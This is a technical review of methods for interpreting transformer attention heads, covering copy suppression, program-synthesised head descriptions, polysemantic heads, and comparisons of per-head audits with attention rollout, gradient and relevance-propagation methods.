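The fourth head attends mostly between places, people and teams. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues suspected that it suppresses attention between things that belong together. They wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in one country when one of them is elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This would happen about 20% of the time by chance.

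The weights are consistent with this result. With the averages subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities was 0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse its sign.

On ordinary text, the pattern is much less clear. Some of the head's examples involve no places, and others involve places all in the same region. This is partly because a token can carry information that an earlier head wrote there, as in the earlier "Ivory Coast" example. Replacing "Ivory Coast" in that text with each of the other African countries gave a median attention weight of 0.27, compared with 0.08 for Zambia and 0.87 for the original. The low weight for Zambia fits suppression of the matching country, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 means that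 something about Ivory Coast matters beyond its not being Zambia.

The 98% figure is therefore good evidence of a mechanism, but it doesn't measure how much of the head's behaviour the mechanism explains. Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

### How much of a head copy suppression explains

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, put a number on coverage for one head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7. Earlier researchers had found it opposing the right answer on narrow tasks. It lowers the logit of "Mary" in the sentences about Mary and John, and lowers the logit of the next token in a repeated random sequence. McDougall and colleagues explain both as copy suppression, which has three steps:

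1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

They first checked the two circuits separately. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten that the head lowers most. For 95.7%, a query that represents the prediction of a token matches that token's key better than any other token's key.

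They then deleted everything from the head's direct contribution to the output that the description doesn't include. They kept contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. Let $D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average change in the model's predictions after this deletion, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ the average change when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced with its mean. The share explained is

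$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Both changes are KL divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. On a large sample of web text, the description explained 76.9%.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits when the change is small. If 23.1% of the divergence remains, the typical error in the logits is about $\sqrt{0.231}$, or 48%, of the head's full effect. A measure that grows in direct proportion to the change should therefore give the description a lower share. Measured by the average absolute change in loss, the description explains 45%. The net change in loss gives 82%, but it lets increases and decreases cancel out.

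The test is also fairly lenient. Many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50%, although none as high as L10H7. And the test keeps the head's own attention weights, so the description doesn't have to predict how strongly the head attends. When McDougall and colleagues calculated the weights only from how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, they recovered 25%. Including related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to only 61%, even with no restriction on what the head could write. They conclude that L10H7 has other important functions.

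The description does help predict self-repair. If L10H7 performs copy suppression, removing the name movers should leave it with less to suppress, so it should oppose "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues found that it did, and that L10H7 and a similar head in the next layer accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

### Replacing heads with Python programs

A program leaves less room for interpretation than a description in words, because it has to produce a definite attention pattern for every text. For *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (June 2026), Hayes, Li and Andreas had a language model write a program for each head in BERT, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-3B. The model was given a summary of a head's strongest attention weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. It wrote a Python function to reproduce the pattern from the text alone,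 then revised it once after being shown the function's best and worst results. The 1,664 programs cost about $150, or nine cents per head.

They measured the fit between the real weights $A$ and the program's weights $\hat A$ by intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

Each row sums to one in both matrices, so if a share $m$ of the total weight overlaps, the IoU is $m/(2-m)$. An IoU of 0.70, about the best median they report, means the program puts 82% of the weight where the head does.

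For each head, they selected the best program from the whole library, which was nearly always one written for a different head. They then replaced the model's attention weights with the program's, starting with the heads whose programs fit best. With 25% of heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this is a 0.15 nat increase in average loss. On six multiple-choice tests, they could replace 30–40% of heads without a significant drop in accuracy.

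Two controls help interpret the perplexity result. Replacing heads with programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads, so the fit matters. Zeroing the same heads raised perplexity less than the wrong programs did, but more than well-fitting programs did in GPT-2 and Llama. In TinyLlama, the programs did no better than zeroing until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks. This would also explain why a wrong program can be worse than zeroing, since it can make an otherwise idle head produce output.

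Attention sinks also make a description seem to fit a head better than it does. Suppose a head always puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and uses the other 0.1 for its real work. A program that attends only to the first token has an IoU of 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, though it describes none of that work. Hayes and colleagues note that many Llama heads attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else.

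They conclude that the programs almost completely capture the functional role of up to 30–40% of heads. The multiple-choice results don't support this. Removing heads preserved accuracy about as well as replacing them with programs until roughly half the heads were gone in GPT-2, and about a third in TinyLlama. Each test also had only 200 questions, so the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. The perplexity results are better evidence, but they cover only simple stories. The programs also replace only the attention weights, so they don't describe what a head writes to the residual stream.

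### How many heads have several jobs?

Kadem and Zheng point out that ablating a polysemantic head can show that the head matters but not which of its functions matters. Researchers using sparse autoencoders have estimated that over 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have more than one function. They trained the autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers, found the ten features that each head writes most strongly, and judged whether these had a common theme. They found one for only 14 of the 144 heads.

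The estimate depends on how strict the judge is. Allowing one or two exceptions would let eight more heads pass and lower the estimate to 85%. The judge also counted a head as polysemantic when its features tracked several unrelated topics, though "tracks the topic" could be a single job. Ten features are a small sample, so even a head that passes may have other jobs. For one head, an ablation supported the judgement. Removing it increased the loss on both copying numbers and completing web addresses, by clearly more than removing other heads in its layer did.

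Deciding what counts as one job is also a problem in translation. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads in EuroLLM 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B that attend to the same relative position for both formality and inflection. Each of these heads could be doing two grammatical jobs or a single positional one.

It is also unclear whether heads become more specialised as models grow. The average fit of Hayes and colleagues' programs rose from 69% in GPT-2 to 79% in Llama, which they attribute to narrower roles, although their appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and describes the Llama fits as only moderate. Kadem and Zheng, however, write that polysemanticity seems to increase with model size. A better fit could also come from heads attending more to the first token, so it isn't enough to show that their roles are narrower.

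### Units other than heads

A polysemantic head might be easier to describe in smaller pieces. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Low-Rank Sparse Attention*, or Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with thousands of small units trained to reproduce the layer's output. Each unit writes along only one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in a layer, and only 64 are active at each token.

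Some units have very specific roles. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three units together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 meets all three conditions.

About half of the units in Pythia-160M came mainly from one original head. A quarter combined two heads, and the rest combined three or more. This suggests that a single behaviour can be spread over several heads, which researchers call *attention superposition*. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this with another method. When they restricted each learned feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer equally well.

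In both cases, the evidence depends on a replacement trained to imitate the layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) instead splits the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces, chosen so that only a few are needed for any given input. In a model with 67 million parameters, one piece of the query matrix had substantial weights in several heads of a layer. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. A pair of other pieces made most of the same heads attend to punctuation and line breaks. The layer's best previous-token head took part in both behaviours and gave only about 60% of its attention to the previous token.

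This is good evidence that heads can share a behaviour, but an auditor could have found the previous-token behaviour by looking at one head. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour visible only when several heads are examined together. They also point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. Its output has many dimensions, so it can write unrelated information in different directions, which later layers can separate. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

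### Behaviours that need many dimensions

Smaller units are easier to describe only if the behaviour divides into small parts. For example, suppose a head should attend from each token to an earlier copy of the same token. If its QK circuit had one dimension, each query and each key would be a single number and the logit would be their product. Any positive query would give the highest logit to the largest key, and any negative query to the smallest, so the head could match at most two tokens in the vocabulary. With two dimensions, it could arrange the tokens around a circle so that each matched itself best. But with 50,000 tokens, a token's match with itself would exceed its match with its neighbour by only about eight parts in a billion, so softmax could not separate them unless the vectors were enormous.

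Experiments with learned units suggest the same. Lorsa reproduced attention layers much less accurately when He and colleagues gave its QK circuits fewer dimensions than the original heads had. They kept the full number of dimensions and saved parameters by making groups of units share a QK circuit, so the units are not fully independent. Jermyn and colleagues had trouble reproducing attention patterns with one-dimensional QK features, though they could not rule out a problem with their training setup.

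Luger and colleagues think that two to six dimensions may be enough for most behaviours, but that some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. The answer-selection head may be an example. Each Lorsa unit can write in only one direction, so a behaviour that copies many different things has to be split among many units. In Pythia-160M, separate induction units handle "you", "ve", last names and abbreviations. Each unit is easy to describe, but an auditor can't tell from a list of them whether the model would also copy a word that none of them covers.

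## How per-head audits compare with attention maps, rollout and gradient methods

GPT-2 Small completes the earlier sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". One way to study this is to find which words in the prompt the answer depended on, for example by removing words and seeing how the prediction changes. This can show that the second "John" matters, but it doesn't identify the heads that respond to it. Researchers found the name movers another way, by looking for the parts of the model that produced the answer. However, knowing that a head copies names doesn't show which words mattered in a particular text.

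Per-head audits examine what each head does, whereas attention maps, rollout, gradients and relevance propagation mostly score how much each input token mattered to a single prediction. In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights can serve as these scores. People still cite that debate when discussing transformers, although it mostly concerned recurrent networks.

### The 2019 dispute

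In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models with a single attention layer. In most of their experiments, an LSTM (an older type of network that processes one word at a time) read the text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. The model gave each vector an attention weight, added up the weighted vectors and predicted a label from the sum. People often coloured the words by weight and presented the coloured text as the reason for the prediction.

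Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and *leave-one-out*, the change in the output when the word is removed. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation of attention was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out. The two other measures generally agreed much better with each other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the LSTM lowers the correlation because its vector at each word can contain information from the whole text.

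In the second experiment, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. But it was large when a model correctly detected diabetes from hospital notes, probably because a few words are reliable signs of the disease.

In the third experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for *adversarial* attention weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but leave the output almost unchanged (within 0.01 for classification). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones highlighted "was", but the model's predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with either set. They conclude that one cannot say the model made its prediction because it attended to "waste".

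Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first experiment but objected to the other two. The adversarial search sets the attention weights directly and separately for each text, whereas the original model computes them from the text with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search can adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

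They proposed four tests:

1. *Uniform weights.* Train the model with equal weights on all words. If it does as well as before, the task doesn't need attention, and manipulating the weights proves little.
2. *Random seeds.* Train the model eight times from different starting points to find out how much attention weights vary anyway.
3. *A simpler model.* Take the weights from the LSTM and impose them on a network that processes each word separately. If they help, they contain information about which words matter.
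4. *A trained adversary.* Train a complete second model to make the same predictions with different attention weights, so that one set of parameters has to work for every text.

The table gives F1 scores for the first and third tests.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
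| Simpler model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simpler model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simpler model, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simpler model, weights from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Uniform weights lowered F1 by less than one point on two news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets from the later tests. On all four remaining tasks, the LSTM's weights improved the simpler model's performance, while the adversary's weights usually made it much worse.

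On IMDb, one adversarially trained model matched the original's predictions almost exactly, with an F1 of 0.906, while its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore confirmed that models can make the same predictions with different attention, but found that this happens much less easily than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

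The third test is also weaker evidence for faithfulness than it may seem. It shows that the weights pick out words useful for the task, but a list of the most predictive words, compiled from the training data without looking at the LSTM, could also pass.

### What carries over to transformer heads

Both papers studied a single set of attention weights just before the prediction. A transformer has hundreds or thousands of heads, and the residual stream carries information past each one. If shuffling one head's attention weights barely changes the output, other heads may be supplying the same information. Shuffling in an early layer also changes the input to every later head, which could not happen in Jain and Wallace's models.

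Their worry about mixed vectors applies at least as strongly to transformers, because every attention layer mixes information between positions, as in the "Ivory Coast" example. The point about alternative weights also applies, and Brunner and colleagues prove a precise version of it for a single head on long texts.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline is easy to adapt for an audit. Giving a head equal weights on all tokens, while leaving its values unchanged, tests whether it matters where the head attends. Zeroing the head tests whether its output matters. For example, if a head only adds an average of the text, equal weights could leave the model's output almost unchanged, while zeroing the head could change it substantially.

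### Averaging heads and rolling attention out

The simplest attention map averages the weights of all heads in a layer, often the last, and takes the row for the position that makes the prediction. It requires only one run of the model, but it hides differences between heads. It also treats each position in the last layer as if it still held information only about its original token.

Abnar and Zuidema addressed the second problem with *attention rollout*, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). The method traces attention back through the layers to the input:

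1. Average the heads in each layer $\ell$ to get one matrix $\bar A^{(\ell)}$, whose rows are queries and whose columns are keys.
2. Mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection that carries each position's own vector forward:

$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I$$

3. Multiply the matrices from the last layer back to the first:

$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

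The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s final vector that rollout assigns to input token $j$.

Take a model with two layers and the two-token text "not good". The first token can attend only to itself. Suppose that "good" gives "not" a weight of 0.8 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second:

$$\bar A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \bar A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

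Adding the residual term gives

$$\hat A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two paths lead from the final "good" back to the input "not". The first moves to "not" in the second layer and stays there, for 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The second stays on "good" in the second layer and moves to "not" in the first, for 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. Rollout therefore assigns 0.43 to "not" and 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 to "good". A map of the last layer alone gives "not" only 0.1.

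The result depends heavily on the residual term. Without it, "not" would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If attention made up only a tenth of each update instead of half, "not" would score 0.09. Rollout uses one half in every layer without measuring how much the heads add.

Attention sinks cause a further problem for rollout in models that predict the next token. The first token attends only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. If every other position puts half of its attention on the first token, a quarter of the remaining share moves there in each layer. After 32 layers, the other tokens together retain $0.75^{32}$, or 0.01%. Because rollout leaves out the value vectors, it would attribute nearly the whole prediction to a token that may carry almost no information.

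Researchers still use rollout, but with narrower claims. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention alone would spread influence, not of how the model's vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout doesn't distinguish between output classes, so it would give the same map for "scratch" and "no scratch".

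Abnar and Zuidema also proposed *attention flow*, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest flow from each input token. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout. They note that both methods can run on one head at a time, but that would still trace where information could have come from without showing what the head produced.

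### Weighting attention by its gradient

To find tokens that supported a particular answer, a map needs information about the output. *Gradient-weighted attention* multiplies each weight by the rate at which the answer's score $y$ rises with it:

$$\text{importance}_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

In the example "the cat sat", the head raised the logit of "down". The gradients for "the", "cat" and "sat" are 0, 2 and 1, and multiplying them by the attention weights gives 0, 1.33 and 0.24. If nothing nonlinear follows the head, these products are exactly the per-position contributions that Gema and colleagues use in Logit-Contribution Scoring. For heads in earlier layers, the gradient also includes a linear estimate of what later layers do with the head's output.

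We can therefore use the same product to map the tokens, by summing it over heads, or to score each head, by comparing that head's values on the needle with its values on the rest of the text.

Gradients can miss a token whose effect has levelled off. If the output is the smaller of $x$ and 1, and $x$ is 2, the gradient is zero, although the output would be zero without $x$. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a blank text, to the real input $x$:

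$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. The contributions of all inputs always add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output. The drawbacks are that the method requires many gradient calculations and that someone must choose a baseline.

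### Relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with the output score and divides it among the model's parts, one layer at a time, back to the input tokens. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed. If two inputs add 6 and 2 to a neuron with a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1.

Attention is harder because it multiplies weights by values. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then sends the weights' half back through softmax to the queries and keys. An earlier version, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values.

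*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting the relevance in half at each multiplication can give different scores for the same function. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 and 3 first, the three numbers receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Setting any of the numbers to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases.

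Softmax is a second source of error. AttnLRP's rule gives logit $s_j$ a relevance proportional to

$$s_j\,a_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k a_k g_k\Big)$$

where $g_j$ is the effect of the weight $a_j$ on the output. This is the logit multiplied by its gradient, so it has the blind spot for redundant keys that Edin and colleagues described. It also depends on the arbitrary level of the logits. In "the cat sat", raising the logits from 0, 2 and 1 to 10, 12 and 11 changes none of the weights, but it multiplies the relevance of the logit for "cat" by six.

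You et al. compared both versions with leave-one-out in BERT. Bypassing softmax raised the average correlation from 0.22 to 0.52 on SST, but only from 0.25 to 0.26 on IMDb. The gain on SST came mainly from the middle and late layers. Rollout reached only 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDb, and integrated gradients did no better than chance.

Leave-one-out is an imperfect reference, though, because it assigns no importance to a word that another word can replace. You et al. also removed words cumulatively and measured the gap between removing the least relevant first and removing the most relevant first, where a larger gap is better. On IMDb, the gap was 6.75 for CP-LRP and 6.36 for AttnLRP, but only 3.14 for leave-one-out. Long reviews tend to state their verdict more than once, so the effect of removing one word does not reliably predict the effect of removing many. On SST, AttnLRP had a slightly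 larger gap than CP-LRP (0.83 and 0.79), the reverse of their order by correlation.

CP-LRP bypasses the softmax, so it also ignores the QK circuit. It can credit a token for the content that a head copied from it, but not for making the head attend to that token. GIM keeps the path through the QK circuit and flattens the softmax, while QK attribution analyzes the circuit directly. To find out why a head attends to a token, an auditor needs GIM, QK attribution or an intervention.

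### Testing a map by removing tokens

Most tests of token importance remove tokens and record what happens to the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat y$. Let $f(x)$ be that confidence, and let $T_k$ be the $k$% of tokens that a method ranks highest. Two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac14\sum_{k} \big[f(x) - f(x \text{ without } T_k)\big] \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac14\sum_{k} \big[f(x) - f(T_k \text{ alone})\big]$$

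with $k$ equal to 5, 10, 20 and 50. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important tokens should hurt. Sufficiency should be low, because those tokens alone should be nearly enough. If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.30 without the top 10% and to 0.85 with only the top 10%, that level contributes 0.60 to the first average and 0.05 to the second.

Both measures depend on many tokens at once, so they can hide a mistake about the top-ranked token, such as giving positive importance to a token that counts against the prediction. The *faithfulness violation test* checks for this mistake by removing the token with the largest absolute importance. A violation occurs if the importance was positive but confidence rises, or if it was negative but confidence falls.

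Liu, Li and colleagues introduced the faithfulness violation test in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022). These are their averages for VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about images.

| Method | Violations | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random importance | 46.8% | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention, last layer | 45.4% | 0.136 | 0.150 |
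| Rollout | 43.4% | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Attention × length of value vector | 42.3% | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.9% | 0.120 | 0.139 |
| Attention × gradient, last layer | 28.7% | 0.127 | 0.145 |
| Relevance × attention gradient, all layers | 26.5% | 0.194 | 0.123 |
| Attention × gradient, all layers | 21.2% | 0.318 | 0.093 |

Plain attention was wrong about the direction of its top token's effect almost as often as random numbers were, and rollout was no better than random on sufficiency. Multiplying attention by its gradient across all layers gave the best results on all three measures.

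Liu and colleagues attribute much of attention's failure to its having no negative values, but their own breakdown suggests that attention weights failed about as much by choosing the wrong token. On one image-question dataset, violations fell from 40% to 27% when they multiplied attention by the sign of the gradient alone, which leaves the top token unchanged. Violations fell to 25% when they instead multiplied by the gradient's absolute value, which can change the top token but still gives no negative values. Multiplying by the full gradient reduced violations to 6%.

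Removal tests somewhat favour gradient methods, because a gradient estimates the effect of a small change to the input. The tests also run the model on damaged text that it might never receive in practice. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing a token to reduce this problem.

### No current method wins on every measure

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared nine sets of importance scores, including random ones, in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which keep or remove each token at random with a probability based on its importance.

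Huang and Chan first had to correct a bias in these measures. A method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text, so it appears to find sufficient evidence. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and one gradient method kept 20. Random scores then beat every established method on sufficiency. To correct this, they raised each method's scores to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text, and then averaged over many such shares.

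They also proposed Grad-ELLM, which multiplies each token's value vector, the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output, and a measure of how well the token matches the query. This last factor is the query-key match rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the text. Grad-ELLM uses it instead of softmax weights so that one strong match does not push the others close to zero. The method then sets negative totals to zero, so the final map shows only support for the answer.

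In the next table, higher is better for both measures.

| Method | Sufficiency, Llama | Sufficiency, Mistral | Comprehensiveness, Llama | Comprehensiveness, Mistral | Seconds per text, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 | – |
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.31 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 | 6.45 |
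| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.95 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 | 45.20 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.32 |

(DeepLIFT compares activations with those on a baseline input, and Value Zeroing zeroes one token's representation at a time.)

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness in both models, but several methods beat it on sufficiency. Its comprehensiveness lead in Llama depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, its average would be 0.550, behind Value Zeroing (0.568), plain attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). In Mistral, it leads DeepLIFT by only 0.003. Huang and Chan also used the same measures they report to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each model and dataset.

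The ranking changes again with other tests. Value Zeroing did best in a test that removed tokens outright, in order of importance, and counted how often Llama's answer flipped. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, plain last-layer attention scored best on sufficiency and nearly matched Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness. A method chosen from a single table of results may lead there only because the test favors it.

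### Two hybrids

Some methods use information about individual heads to explain single predictions, or the reverse. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, let each prediction choose its own attention map. For a BERT model with 12 layers of 12 heads, their method works as follows:

1. Combine the heads by averaging them, multiplying them or selecting one, which gives 14 options.
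2. Combine the layers in the same way, for another 14 options.
3. Turn the resulting matrix into one number per token in one of four ways, such as reading off the row of the classification marker. This gives 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 maps.
4. Replace each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and record the change in the prediction. Choose the map whose weights agree best with these changes, counting highly ranked tokens most.

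The chosen maps easily beat both integrated gradients and the usual average of all heads and layers on this measure of agreement. This result is partly circular, because the method selects maps by the same measure. A separate check compares the maps with words that people had marked as reasons for the label, although this tests plausibility more than faithfulness. In that check on BERT, choosing one combination for the whole dataset gave an average rank of 2.4 among ten methods, ahead of 3.6 for choosing one separately for each prediction.

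Unless the map also uses a single layer, selecting "head 6" in this method combines the sixth head of all 12 layers rather than selecting a single component. These heads have only their number in common. The choice can improve a token map, but that improvement is not evidence that any head has a role.

Mylonas and colleagues also tried skipping softmax, so the maps could contain negative numbers. With the usual averaging, this gave the worst results on BERT by their measure, and many maps contained only negative numbers. A negative logit doesn't mean a token counts against the prediction, since the zero point of the logits is arbitrary.

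Wenzel, Grüner and Strodthoff (2024), in *Insights into the inner workings of transformer models for protein function prediction*, came closer to a per-head audit. They trained ProtBert, a protein model with 480 heads, to predict properties such as whether a protein belongs to a cell membrane. They then applied integrated gradients inside the model, measuring how much each head's output contributes to the prediction at each position as the input moves from the baseline to the real protein. This produces one importance map per head, rather than the usual single map for the whole model.

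For every protein, they correlated each head's map with annotated regions, such as those that cross the membrane. They tested whether the correlations were positive across proteins, correcting for false discoveries across the 480 heads. They also required a head's total contribution to the prediction to be positive. Several heads passed both tests for membrane proteins and membrane-crossing regions, but none did for active sites or binding sites.

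For the label "catalytic activity", importance at the input did not correlate with the annotations, but the maps for some individual heads matched active sites.

This method usefully covers both where a head's output arises and whether that output supports the prediction, but it has gaps. A position deep in the model holds information from other residues, so a match there may not mean that the residue itself mattered. Membrane-crossing regions also contain many water-repelling amino acids, so a head that detects only those could pass. The contributions are estimated from gradients, so showing that the model needs these heads would require ablating them.

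### When a per-head audit is worth its cost

| Method | Question answered | Cost | Treatment of softmax | Treatment of signs | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | Where do the heads look on average? | One run | Takes the weights as given | None | Counts sinks and idle heads in full |
| Rollout | Where could attention have brought information from? | One run, plus matrix products | Takes the weights as given | None | Gives the same map for every answer |
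| Attention × gradient | Which attended tokens support this answer? | One run forward and one backward | Takes the weights as given, with a gradient for each | Positive and negative | Misses effects that have levelled off |
| Integrated gradients | Which tokens explain the difference from a baseline? | Often 16 or more gradient calculations | Follows gradients through it | Positive and negative | Depends on the baseline |
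| Relevance propagation | How does the output score divide among the tokens? | One run forward and one backward | Passes through it or bypasses it | Positive and negative | Depends on the rules for dividing relevance |
| Leave-one-out | Does the answer change without this token? | One run per token | Recomputes it | Positive and negative | Misses redundant tokens |
| Best attention matrix per decision | Which attention map best matches the effects of removing tokens? | One run per token, plus scoring hundreds of maps | Uses weights or logits | Only with logits, and unreliable | Selects and judges by the same measure |
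| Integrated gradients per head | Which heads contribute, and at which positions? | Many gradient calculations | Follows gradients through it | Positive and negative | Positions deep in the model mix tokens |
| Per-head audit | What does this head read and write, and does the model need it? | Often thousands of runs | Records logits and sink weight separately | Positive and negative for writing and ablation | Backup heads and unrelated second jobs |

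Ablating each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads on 100 prompts takes 102,400 runs, not counting random controls, patching or tests on ordinary text. That is wasteful if the only question is which words drove one decision. It is also unnecessary for checking whether a classifier relies on a suspicious feature, such as the text on the X-rays, because altering the feature tests that directly.

A per-head audit is worth the effort when someone plans to act on the head itself, by pruning it, steering it or monitoring it for signs of a behaviour. A token map cannot support any of these uses, because two heads can respond to the same word with opposite effects, as when name movers raise the probability of "Mary" and copy-suppression heads lower it. An audit is also useful when people will reuse a claim about a mechanism on many new inputs, since a token map describes only the text it came from.

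Methods that need less compute can narrow the search. Removing words shows which ones the model depends on, and Michel and colleagues' gradient score ranks the heads quickly. If that leaves 20 candidates, ablating them one at a time on the same 100 prompts takes 2,000 runs. The shortlist will miss some heads, particularly backup heads and those whose gradients cancel inside softmax, so an auditor who needs to find every head involved should also ablate heads in groups.
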